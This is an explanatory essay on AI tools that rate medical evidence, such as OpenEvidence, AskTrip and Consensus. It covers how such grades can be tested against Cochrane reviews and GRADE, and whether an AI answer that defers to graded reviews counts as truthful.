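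The two methods also grade different things. According to BMJ Best Practice, GRADE's users first choose the question and the outcomes that matter, then take an effect estimate for each outcome, ideally from a systematic review. OpenEvidence grades the published evidence that its answer cites. Suppose a drug has five good trials on pain and a few case reports of liver failure. GRADE's raters would give two grades and, if they had to combine them, would usually take the lower. A single letter for the whole answer could be an A because of the pain trials. OpenEvidence scores the papers it retrieved, so a trial that its search missed can't affect the letter. Nadler doesn't include publication bias in his list of factors.

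OpenEvidence has a fair reply to some of this criticism, which is that formal graded reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions doctors face. The company presents the feature as a complement to such reviews and "a starting point" that doctors will help to improve. It partners with Cochrane and says it will keep showing expert reviews and guidelines where they exist. For a question that nobody has reviewed, a rough letter grade may well be better than none. But where a Cochrane review exists, an A could appear beside its "low certainty" rating for the same treatment, with nothing to explain the difference.

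Independent work on OpenEvidence has so far tested its answers and references but not its letter grades. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations it gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found that the product sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. If an answer misstates the studies, a correct A for those studies gives readers false comfort.

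There is some encouraging evidence that models can rate papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes and cancer, and most of the models' ratings of the strength of evidence were within one level of the experts' consensus. However, a difference of one level is enough to change an A to a B.

### AskTrip's Answer Score

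AskTrip, the question-answering tool of the medical search engine Trip, rates the evidence and the answer separately. In Trip Database's first description of this system, called the Answer Score, each gets 1 to 3 points. The evidence rating depends on study type, consistency and directness, and is lower for trials, reviews and guidelines with methodological problems. The answer rating depends on whether the text addresses the question, reports the evidence faithfully and draws conclusions of the right strength.

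The company's example is the question of whether 10 percent salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The evidence scored 1 because the closest article the search found covered a different concentration for an unrelated condition. The answer scored 3 because it correctly explained that salicylic acid, which petroleum jelly lacks, breaks down hardened skin, and it acknowledged that no study had compared the two products. A single score would have to average these two scores or omit one.

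The company planned to release the score in early May 2026, and it was in use by September at the latest. By then the display also had a coloured overall rating, which undid much of the benefit of having two scores. Trip Database (2026) describes a clinician who asked AskTrip about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. The answer was cautious and called the treatment investigational, but next to it was a green box with the word "Good". The clinician and a medical student thought this meant that AskTrip favoured the treatment more than another tool they were comparing it with did. It took them a little while to realise that the green referred to the quality of the answer.

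One librarian who commented on the post was unsurprised, because Trip's search engine already uses colours to show where a study ranks in the hierarchy of evidence. Its users had learned to read colour as a sign of strong evidence. Another librarian suggested printing the rating as text straight after the conclusion.

Just over a week later, the company removed the colours and the overall rating. Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) describes the new display, which shows "evidence base" and "answer quality" as two neutral ratings. The change is sensible, though the company has not published a test of whether doctors now read the ratings correctly. The evidence rating also still covers only the evidence that AskTrip found, so a reader can't tell whether a 1 means that nobody has studied the question or that the search missed the studies.

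### The Consensus Meter

For yes-or-no questions with enough relevant papers, Consensus, a search tool for research papers, sorts the papers into "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no". It shows the share of each in a coloured bar but doesn't grade the evidence. A July guide from Clarkson University (2026) still presents the bar as a feature.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, asked it whether chess training improves children's school performance. Tay (2025), in *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, gives the result for 17 studies:

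| Label | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 41% |
| Possibly | 2 | 12% |
| Mixed | 4 | 24% |
| No | 4 | 24% |

Tay concludes that the evidence points to chess having no effect, because the better-designed studies were among the more negative results. Alongside the bar, Consensus shows how many papers in each group are "tier one", meaning randomised trials, systematic reviews or meta-analyses, and none of the seven "yes" papers was. A user who looked only at the bar would have concluded that chess helps.

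The meter did worse in tests by a science communicator at McGill University in September 2025. For "Can ivermectin treat cancer?", most of the bar showed "yes", while the text beside it said there was not enough evidence in humans, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*. The meter had counted laboratory and animal studies, although people who ask that question usually want to know about humans. The same tests found misleading bars for craniosacral therapy, essential oils and skin contact with fentanyl. The answers also changed with the phrasing. A question about the "benefits" of cupping got a favourable answer, while one about the "scientific consensus" on cupping got a sceptical answer that used different papers.

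Most of these tests used the free mode, which reads at most 10 papers and only their abstracts. The paid modes read up to 20 or 50, with full texts when freely available. Consensus also lets users filter papers by study design and sample size, and marks whether it read the whole paper or just the abstract. It guarantees that every paper it cites exists, and neither Tay nor the McGill tester found an invented one. Tay, in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, notes that the company doesn't present the meter as a small meta-analysis, and recommends it as a way to start a conversation about the literature. However, the meter still looks like a result because it shows percentages in a bar.

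### Why counting studies fails

The meter is a form of vote counting, and better labels would not fix it. Suppose a drug works, and 20 teams each run a trial too small to detect the effect reliably. Each trial has 30 percent power, meaning a 30 percent chance of a statistically significant result. On average, 6 trials will find a significant benefit and 14 will not. A meter that labelled those 14 "no" would show 70 percent against the drug.

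Pooling the same trials gives the opposite answer. The z-score of a result is its distance from zero in standard errors, and a result is significant if z exceeds 1.96. For a trial to pass that mark 30 percent of the time, its average z must be 0.52 below it:

average z in one trial = 1.96 − 0.52 = 1.44

When reviewers pool n trials of equal size, the standard error shrinks by the square root of n, so z grows by the same factor:

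pooled z = 1.44 × √20 = 6.4

If the drug did nothing, the chance of a result this far from zero would be less than one in a billion. The count can mislead even if every trial was reported accurately, because none of the 14 could rule out chance on its own.

More trials make the pooled result clearer but don't improve the count. With 80 such trials, the pooled z would be about 12.8, but the meter would still show 30 percent for "yes". The probability that most trials find a significant benefit is about 2 percent with 20 trials and even smaller with 80.

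Counting studies can also overstate support when journals leave out unwelcome results. For the antidepressant trials, a meter based only on journal articles would have shown 94 percent for "yes", while the US drug regulator judged only 51 percent of the trials positive.

Counting only the best studies, as a careful user of the chess meter might, does not solve the problem either. If the randomised trials of chess were small, several could find no significant effect even if chess helped a little, just like the 14 trials of the drug. The count may also include a meta-analysis that covers some of those trials, which are then counted twice. To find out whether chess helps, someone has to extract each study's effect size and standard error, and pool them.

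Elicit makes that easier than Consensus does because users can add columns to its table of studies, including one for effect sizes, though they still have to check and weigh the figures. The tool scite labels each passage that cites a study according to whether it supports the study, contrasts with it or only mentions it. This can lead a reader to a failed replication she would have missed. But ten supporting citations might all come from one research group, or from papers with no new data, so the number of citations doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

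## Testing a system that grades evidence

With no independent test of EvidenceGrade's letters available, a hospital deciding whether to rely on them can't look up how often an A is deserved. It could run its own test by giving the system some claims and comparing its grades with the correct ones. But no list of correct grades exists, and the available substitutes test different things:

| Reference standard | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
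|---|---|---|
| Published grades | The system gives the same grades as the original reviewers | Whether it judged the evidence or remembered the answer |
| A fresh expert panel | The system judges unfamiliar evidence much as experts do | Whether the experts' grades are any good |
| Later evidence | Claims with high grades hold up better than claims with low ones | Whether old and new studies share the same flaw |

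The easiest test is to compare a system's grades with published ones. Cochrane's *Data and tools* offers the raw data from its reviews, including risk-of-bias judgements and the reasons for them, as "AI-ready" downloads. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, staff of Pfizer and Elicit treated Cochrane's published decisions as the correct answers for screening and extraction. But if a system disagrees with a published grade because it found a newer trial or detected a mistake, the test will count that as an error.

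A new panel can grade evidence that no one has graded before, as long as its members don't see the system's output first, but they will still disagree with one another. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), pairs of professional reviewers separately graded 160 bodies of evidence and agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect). A hospital should therefore measure how well its experts agree before it judges the system. If the system agrees with each expert as closely as they agree with one another, it has done about as well as this kind of test can show.

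Grades can be tested against later evidence, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the grades. If new trials keep overturning claims that a system rated "high", its grades are too generous, even if every expert agreed with them. The main drawback is having to wait for the new evidence.

### When the system has already seen the answer

In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz ask which of two medical students you would trust more: Kai, who scored 95 percent after seeing a leaked copy of the exam, or Ren, who scored 68 percent without seeing it. Many tests of language models are like Kai's exam, because the model may have read the published review during training or may find it by searching the web, as Gemini probably did with the IPCC's labels.

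A tester can switch off web search and use only reviews published after the model's training ended. This is harder with a commercial product, because the company may change the model without notice and may not let the tester turn off search.

A tester can also alter the evidence. In the corticosteroid example, they could rename the drug and change the interval from 6–52 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients to 15–43. Because the new interval is entirely above 10, a system that reads the evidence will stop lowering the grade of "saves at least 10" for imprecision. A system that remembers the original review may still lower it.

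Developers can also leak the answers by adjusting their prompts until the test score improves. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 claims, and each prompt would be right 70 percent of the time in the long run. If their scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would score about 78 percent by luck. Prompts usually make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from luck would be smaller, but the best score would still be too high. To prevent this, developers can lock the test set, putting it aside until the prompt is final.

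### What published evaluations leave out

Hardly any researchers report locking the test set before refining the prompt. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, searched nine databases up to 1 December 2025 for tests of language models on tasks such as screening and extraction. They found 229 studies covering 440 tasks. The studies did not report this step for 439 of the tasks (99.8 percent).

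Some of the researchers may have locked their test sets without mentioning it, but readers can't tell which ones. The reports also leave out much else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.52 for transparency, 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol, the plan that researchers write in advance. If readers don't know which model a study tested, they can't repeat the test or tell whether the result applies to the product on sale.

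Lai and colleagues nevertheless rated 60.6 percent of their risk-of-bias assessments as low risk. That offers a buyer little reassurance, because the same studies almost never documented a basic protection against inflated scores.

The researchers were more careful in their wording than in their reporting. For 64.8 percent of tasks, they claimed that a model outperformed some comparator, and for 47.5 percent, that it was ready for practical use, but they qualified 93.3 percent of the readiness claims. Two-thirds of the survey's 837 claims were weak rather than strong. But cautious wording doesn't correct an inflated number, which a buyer is likely to remember.

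### CESAR

Cochrane is running its own test, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR), inside reviews that its authors are updating anyway. In a paper of the same name, Gartlehner describes the design, which he and his team borrowed from platform trials of COVID-19 treatments. Those trials compared several drugs with one shared control group, dropped drugs that failed and added new ones without starting again.

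CESAR tests AI tools instead of drugs, with review teams using conventional methods as the shared control. The researchers plan to cover 10 to 15 review updates and three tasks: screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data. Each review will be randomly assigned a tool. The researchers will compare people working alone with people using AI and with AI working alone. They will also repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results change.

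Developers submitted 48 tools, and Cochrane chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. It based the choice on information from the developers rather than on using the tools. Cochrane stresses that the choice is not an endorsement. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the two institutions he works for, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal financial relationship with either company.

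CESAR drops a tool if it crosses either of two limits. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, gives these figures:

| Measure | Drop the tool if its score is below | Or if the top of its 95% interval is below |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | 92% | 97% |

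A tool must also be dropped if more than 3 percent of the data it extracts contain major errors, meaning ones that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

The second limit makes a tool harder to reject when data are scarce. If a tool finds 18 of 20 eligible studies, its interval reaches about 97 percent, so it is kept. If it finds 180 of 200, also 90 percent, the interval reaches only about 93 percent and the tool is rejected. Passing an early check in a few small reviews is therefore weak evidence that a tool is good.

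The limits for screening come from a survey of what people in the field expect of AI, and they may expect more than human reviewers achieve. The human reviewers in the otto-SR test kept 82 percent of eligible studies, so on a large enough sample CESAR's rules would have rejected them too. Comparing a rejected tool with the shared control group will show whether it was worse than the people it would have replaced. The control group makes mistakes as well. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15 percent of the data items people extract for reviews contain errors, though most of the errors are minor.

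CESAR had published no results by early December 2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) said it expected findings later in the year. Even good results won't show that a tool can grade evidence, because none of the three tasks involves judging bias or certainty. The error analysis, in which the researchers trace how mistakes in screening and extraction change the meta-analysis and the certainty rating, will probably be the most useful result for graded answers. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that no earlier study has tried to measure this.

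### Who has to show what

RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis) is a set of three guidance papers by more than 30 authors from review organisations around the world. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, list duties for each group involved:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developers | Build and test tools openly, and disclose where a tool works best, its limitations and any interests |
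| Methodologists | Evaluate tools impartially and develop standards |
| Organisations that produce reviews | Set clear policies on AI and monitor its use |
| Reviewers | Take responsibility for the review, report how they used AI and obey the law |

Reviewers are responsible for showing that a tool is suitable. Before they use it, they have to ask what it is for, where its training and test data came from, whether anyone has validated it, whether their team can use it properly, and what its licence and documentation allow. They then use the tool, use it with safeguards, or reject it. Flemyng's reasons for rejecting a tool include having no published validation in a relevant setting, and performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies. A review team would currently have both reasons to hesitate over using EvidenceGrade.

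The current advice is to use any tool based on a language model only with safeguards. RAISE distinguishes two kinds, verification and validation. In verification, a person checks the output, for example by reading a drafted protocol. In validation, reviewers test the tool on part of their own review before trusting it with the rest. RAISE requires validation for screening, extraction and judging the quality of studies.

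RAISE's advice also depends on how a product is used. Its February 2026 table lists AI search agents such as Elicit and Undermind as acceptable for getting a sense of the literature, but says reviewers should not use them for formal evidence retrieval. A product that grades whatever its search agent found is using the agent in a way that RAISE advises reviewers against.

RAISE was written for review teams, which have a librarian, a statistician and months to work with. A patient using a chatbot can't validate it, so the hospital or company that offers the chatbot has to do so. RAISE also doesn't specify how accurate a tool must be, because the field hasn't agreed on that. Whoever runs the test should at least choose a pass mark before seeing the results.

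### Do claims with higher grades last longer?

If GRADE works, findings with high certainty should change less than others when new trials arrive. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) tested this on 150 Cochrane reviews that reviewers later updated with more data:

| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
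| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

Effect sizes followed the same pattern. For high-certainty findings, the odds ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.06, with no overall tendency to grow or shrink, so an odds ratio of 0.80 would move to about 0.75 or 0.85. For the three lower grades, the typical factor was between 1.12 and 1.33. A factor of 1.33 could move 0.80 to 1.06, turning an apparent benefit into a slight harm.

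So a grade of "high" seems to be informative, but the study found no consistent difference between the other three grades and was too small to rule one out. The 11-point gap between moderate and low, for example, has a margin of error of about 18 points. Very low certainty results may also look more stable than they are, because a result that was too imprecise to be significant both before and after the update can count as unchanged.

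The results were more orderly when findings were grouped by the number of faults reviewers had found in the evidence. Findings with no faults kept their direction and significance 93 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those with one fault, 68 percent with two and 62 percent with three. This further supports giving the reasons for a grade along with the label.

A stable result can still be wrong, however. Pooled results from many large trials barely change when someone adds another trial, whatever the trials' quality. If all the trials share a flaw, such as patients knowing what they are taking, the update will repeat the original error.

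The 2015 study by Gartlehner and colleagues was less favourable to GRADE. The researchers took 50 findings whose evidence Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each based on more than eight trials, and reconstructed the evidence available at earlier dates. Thirteen reviewers graded this earlier evidence without knowing the final results. The researchers counted an early estimate as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and matched it in statistical significance.

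Of the estimates that the reviewers rated high, 71 to 76 percent were stable, depending on the definition of "similar". In an earlier survey, experts had expected at least 86 percent. But at least 54 percent of the estimates with the lowest grade were stable too, when experts had expected no more than 33 percent. The researchers summed this up with a concordance index:

C = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

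Each pair contains one estimate that stayed stable and one that changed, and the order is right if the stable estimate had the higher grade. Guessing would score 0.50, and perfect grades would score 1. The reviewers scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

This probably underrates GRADE. Only 17 of the 160 partial bodies of evidence got a high grade, so that percentage would have changed noticeably if one or two more of them had proved stable. The sample also included only questions that researchers eventually settled, which left out those where new trials kept contradicting old ones and a low grade would have been a useful warning.

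### Running the same test on AI grades

A developer could reuse the 2015 design by giving the system only the early trials on each question and having it grade them. The developer would then calculate how many of the system's estimates at each grade turned out to be stable, and compare the system's concordance index with that of human reviewers who graded the same evidence. If the system scored higher, that would be evidence that it grades better than people do, which a test against human grades cannot show.

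Testing the system on old trials can be misleading because the model may have been trained on the results of later ones. A model given only the trials from before 2005 could still draw on a famous trial from 2010. Disguising the drug and the numbers would help, but the safest method is to record the system's grades now and compare them with the results of new trials.

Testing grades against later changes in reviews' conclusions takes many reviews and years of waiting. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010. By June 2017, reviewers had updated 293 of them. Of these, 204 had a meta-analysis of the main outcome, and only 8 of those changed their conclusion. At that rate, a developer who wanted 50 changed conclusions would need to grade about 4,300 reviews and wait some seven years. An AI system can grade thousands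 of reviews, but no buyer can wait that long. Measuring how far each estimate moves would give useful results sooner, because every update with new trials would then count.

The developer would also have to exclude updates that changed for other reasons. *When and how to update systematic reviews* describes a Cochrane review of iron supplements in places with malaria. The review first reported "no significant difference" from placebo. Its update included a GRADE assessment and concluded with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria. A test that compared only the two conclusions could count the better method as a failure of the earlier evidence.

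### A short test set

A buyer who can't wait for new trials can start with five cases that a grading system should handle correctly. The buyer can invent the evidence for most of them, so that no published answer exists. Each case has a second version with one fact changed, to check whether the grade changes for the right reason.

| Case | Evidence | A sound answer | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
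| Strong trial, contrary observational data | A well-run trial of 20,000 people finds that a vitamin doesn't prevent heart attacks (risk ratio 1.00, 0.93 to 1.08). Three cohort studies find 25 percent fewer | High certainty of little or no effect | The trial has 400 people and an interval of 0.45 to 2.2. Certainty falls to low |
| Meta-analysis of weak studies | Twelve small trials agree that a treatment reduces pain, but all the patients knew what they were getting | Moderate certainty at most, lowered for risk of bias | The patients didn't know. Certainty rises |
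| Rare harm | None of 3,000 patients taking a drug in trials had liver failure | The trials can't rule out a rare harm | A registry of 500,000 users has 50 cases, where 5 would be expected. The drug probably raises the risk |
| Retracted trial | The five invented trials with one fabrication, which the journal has now retracted | Recalculates without it: risk ratio 0.95, low certainty | No retraction yet. The answer warns that the result depends on one trial |
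| Claims of unequal strength | Cochrane's review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking | A separate grade for each outcome | The question concerns a result that the reviewers did not grade. The answer gives no Cochrane grade |

In the rare-harm case, a careless system will report that the drug is safe because nobody in the trials was harmed. But if the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 patients would still be about 5 percent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The registry suggests a risk of 1 in 10,000, which trials of this size would usually miss. The registry evidence is observational, but a tenfold increase in risk is large enough for raters to consider moving that evidence up two levels.

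The e-cigarette case uses a real review, so it tests whether the system reports grades accurately, not whether it can work them out. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* rates the certainty of each outcome from direct comparisons between treatments. It also includes a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons, but leaves those results ungraded. If the system gives one of them a grade taken from the direct comparisons, it is reporting an expert judgement that nobody made.

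The buyer should run each case several times, since a system that is only sometimes right isn't reliable. A failure is a good reason to look more closely or reject the system, but passing five cases proves little, because a system that fails on 45 percent of such cases would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all five. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 20, the buyer would need 59 different cases with no failures.

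## Whether deferring to graded reviews makes an answer truthful

A system could pass 59 test cases in a row and still report a high grade for a claim that later turns out to be false. Whether its answer was truthful depends on what the answer claimed. One possible defence is that a graded answer is truthful if it accurately reports what a public appraisal, carried out under published rules, concluded and how certain the reviewers were, even if the appraisal was wrong about the drug or the policy.

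### What deference makes true

Suppose reviewers have graded the evidence on the herbal migraine extract, with its single trial of 30 people, and a chatbot writes one of these sentences:

1. Reviewers rated the evidence that the extract prevents migraine as very low certainty.
2. The evidence that the extract prevents migraine is weak.
3. The extract probably doesn't prevent migraine.

Deferring to the reviewers makes the first sentence true whether or not the extract works. It also gives good grounds for the second, although reviewers can make mistakes. It doesn't support the third, because a low grade doesn't mean the extract is unlikely to work. A chatbot needs another reason to write the third sentence, such as how few herbal extracts have ever worked, and should state that reason separately.

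"High certainty" means that reviewers are confident about where the true effect lies, so anyone who trusts them has reason to believe the claim itself, but "very low certainty" gives that person almost no reason to believe or disbelieve it. If someone asks whether the extract works and the evidence is graded very low, a system that defers to the reviewers can only describe the state of the research, and it should make clear that this doesn't answer the question.

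Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. They would hold systems to truthfulness first, because people can check a statement against the world without working out what a machine believes. They also worry that a system rewarded for a falsehood could come to believe it and so pass an honesty test.

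By this definition the first sentence is truthful, but so is "the extract's manufacturer concluded that it works", if the manufacturer did. An answer can truthfully repeat almost any claim by attributing it to its source. Deference is therefore only as good as the appraisal behind it, which is why the defence applies only to public appraisals with published rules.

Evans and colleagues also propose that systems should, at a minimum, avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is useful for judging what readers take away from an answer. Most people who read "reviewers concluded that this drug probably saves lives" will come away thinking that the drug saves lives. If the system has good reason to believe otherwise, attributing the claim accurately does little to excuse the answer.

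### The case for deferring

Readers can check a published grade by opening the review, seeing which trials the reviewers included, and reading why they lowered the rating. A model can also give reasons for its own verdict, but they may not be the reasons that produced it.

A developer that defers to graded reviews also applies the same rule whichever side it helps. Cochrane's 2021 review of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine found, with moderate certainty, no association with autism (rate ratio 0.93, 0.85 to 1.01). Its 2023 review of measures against respiratory viruses concluded, also with moderate certainty, that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to flu-like or COVID-like illness (risk ratio 0.95, 0.84 to 1.09). Different political camps in the United States tend to welcome these two findings, and a developer that defers to Cochrane has to report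 both.

A company whose model defers to graded reviews also doesn't have to settle such disputes itself, which matters when its product answers millions of people. Evans and colleagues propose new bodies to judge disputed statements by AI systems. Reviewers have already done part of that work for questions where they have graded the evidence.

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things a novice can use to decide which experts to trust: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track record. A graded review sets out the reviewers' arguments and usually discloses their interests. Studies of how often graded findings hold up in new trials give a rough track record.

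Goldman warns that agreement from further experts may count for nothing. Suppose expert A endorses a claim X, and then B does too. B's agreement changes the odds on X by this factor:

P(B agrees, given that X is true and A agrees) / P(B agrees, given that X is false and A agrees)

If B copies A, both probabilities are 1 and so is the factor. A user who consults ten chatbots that quote the same Cochrane review therefore learns no more from all ten than from the first.

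Philosophers also disagree about how completely to defer. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who defers in this way cannot notice when the authority goes badly wrong, and she would treat experts as advisers instead. Lackey's view suits AI systems better, because a system that let a review's grade replace all its other information would keep reporting that grade after a journal had retracted the main trial.

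### Graded claims that later prove wrong

For "A Decade of Reversal" (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the new evidence contradicted the practice. That rate can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and editors of leading journals like surprising results. Still, the finding is a serious objection to deferring to medical opinion.

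Reversals of established medical practices are a weaker objection to deferring to grades, because many of those practices would not have earned a good grade. In 1991, Meir Stampfer and Graham Colditz pooled observational studies of women who took oestrogen after the menopause and found 44 percent less coronary heart disease (relative risk 0.56). GRADE did not exist yet, but under Core GRADE's rules this evidence would start at low certainty. The relative risk is not below 0.5, so the size of the effect would give raters no reason to raise the grade. An answer that followed the grade in 1995 would have been "hormones may reduce heart disease (low certainty)". In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women, found 29 percent more coronary heart disease among those who took oestrogen with progestin.

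Other reversals do count against grades. A trial published in 2001 found that drotrecogin alfa, a drug for severe sepsis, cut deaths within 28 days from 30.8 to 24.7 percent. In 2008, a guideline panel that used GRADE rated the evidence as moderate for most patients at high risk of death and weakly recommended the drug. In a second trial, 26.4 percent of patients given the drug died, compared with 24.2 percent given placebo, and the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, withdrew the drug in 2011.

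A chatbot that wrote "this drug probably reduces deaths (moderate certainty)" in 2008 would have misled its users about the drug, but it would have correctly described what was known at the time. By the standard of Evans and colleagues, the statement was false but not negligent. The same statement in 2012 would have been negligent, because a search would have found the second trial.

"Probably" also means that some claims rated moderate will turn out to be wrong. If none did, the reviewers would have been too cautious and should have rated them high. It would be fair to object if these claims were wrong more often than readers expect, but the studies of updated Cochrane reviews are too small to show whether they are.

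Old reviews need similar treatment. A system should give the year of the grade, search for later trials, and report any that could change it. Questions with no review are harder, because a chatbot that only deferred would often have nothing to report. It would be true and useful to say "No panel has graded this", but the chatbot must not say "there is no good evidence", since reviewers may just not have got round to the question.

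### Values inside a grade

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how strong the evidence must be before they accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. A toxicologist should want more evidence before declaring a food additive safe than a manufacturer needs before accepting a batch of belt buckles. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a hypothesis's probability and let others decide, without accepting or rejecting it themselves.

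Rudner had anticipated this reply. Someone who reports a probability of 80 percent has accepted that figure as right and has had to decide when to stop checking it, so Jeffrey's advice reduces the role of values but doesn't remove it.

GRADE follows much of Jeffrey's advice, since its users rate certainty separately from the strength of a recommendation. But the ratings need a threshold, so somebody has to judge whether saving 5 lives per 1,000 is enough to matter or whether it takes 10. GRADE also starts evidence from observational studies at low certainty. That protects patients from useless treatments, but it slows the response to harms that nobody can ethically test in a trial.

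Some published grades depend more on value judgments than their readers might suspect. The US Preventive Services Task Force gave routine mammograms for women in their forties a C in 2016 and a B in 2024. It had moderate certainty in both years, but it judged the net benefit small in 2016 and moderate in 2024, after weighing deaths prevented against false alarms and unnecessary treatment. Rising cancer rates and new modelling contributed to the change. A reader who saw only the letters would think the evidence had become stronger.

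An AI system can reduce the problem by reporting the certainty, the size of each benefit and the size of each harm separately, and by showing how the grade changes with the threshold. It can't undo choices that reviewers made earlier, such as which outcomes to study, but those choices are on record, unlike the values a model absorbed in training.

### Choosing between authorities

When reviewing bodies disagree, a developer who has decided to defer to them still doesn't know which one to follow. Blueprints and the Campbell reviewers disagree about Multisystemic Therapy largely because they ask different questions, so a system can report both ratings and the question behind each.

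Cochrane's mask review is a more awkward case because the disagreement was inside one organisation. After commentators said the review had shown that masks don't work, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called this reading misleading. She said that the review had examined efforts to promote mask wearing and that its results were inconclusive. Yet the review used the phrase "probably makes little or no difference", which is GRADE's standard wording for a conclusion of moderate certainty.

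Setting a threshold for how large a reduction matters partly reconciles the two. The interval runs from 16 percent fewer illnesses to 9 percent more. The studies haven't excluded a 10 percent reduction, so "inconclusive" is fair if a reduction of that size matters to people. Many participants who were asked to wear masks also didn't do so consistently, so the trials can't show the effect of wearing a mask consistently. An accurate answer would state the claim the trials tested, give the interval, and mention the editor's statement.

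The choice of authority can also be political. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture whatever body judges truth and use it for propaganda or censorship. They also warn that a fixed arbiter could gradually make today's beliefs hard to correct.

Official bodies sometimes change their positions for reasons other than new evidence. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, under a health secretary who had long criticised vaccines, revised its page on vaccines and autism. The new text stated that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. A chatbot with a rule to defer to the national health agency would have changed its answer immediately.

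A rule to defer to graded appraisals would have been more reliable. No study can rule out every possible effect, so a GRADE rating is tied to a threshold. For the measles vaccine, the upper end of Cochrane's confidence interval is a 1 percent increase in the rate of autism. The page gave no comparable figure, so readers could not judge how large a risk had not been ruled out.

A developer can choose which review bodies to defer to by their procedures, and publish its criteria before looking at any conclusions. It might require a body to describe its search, include studies regardless of their results, disclose conflicts of interest and explain each grade. People will dispute the criteria, and some will suspect the developer of choosing criteria that favour bodies it already likes. They can test that suspicion by looking for a body that meets the criteria and reaches conclusions the developer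 would rather not report.

### Where the IPCC's authority comes from

An appraisal of climate research might deserve deference because it sums up the research well or because of how people agreed on it. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) stresses the second reason. More than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers worked on the IPCC's sixth assessment. Governments and some of the authors then approved the summaries for policymakers by consensus. Countries seldom question the result in climate negotiations because they have already agreed to it.

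Buck and colleagues argue that the IPCC exists to create a consensus that is both scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate, and that AI might be very good at producing scientific authority while undermining political legitimacy. In one of their scenarios, which are thought experiments rather than predictions, people come to trust AI summaries more than human ones. Groups with an agenda then produce "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same literature, and readers choose the version they like. IPCC authors have to justify each departure from an AI's conclusions.

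Something similar has happened without AI. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a climate report by five authors the energy secretary had picked. In September, the National Academies published a report whose findings were much closer to the IPCC's.

If an AI system read all the climate research and arrived at exactly the IPCC's confidence levels, its report would be as accurate as the IPCC's. But negotiators could not treat it as common ground, because no government would have agreed to it. Government approval doesn't make a finding about warming any truer. It matters to someone who asks a chatbot what countries have accepted, but someone who asks whether human activity is warming the planet needs the synthesis of the research.

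Government approval of IPCC summaries also catches errors. A sentence approved by both oil exporters and low-lying island states has been checked by governments with strong and opposite reasons to object. However, approval can also remove true statements. In 2014, governments cut figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, although the figures stayed in the full report. A system that reports IPCC findings should therefore search the chapters as well as the summary, and note which one each finding comes from.

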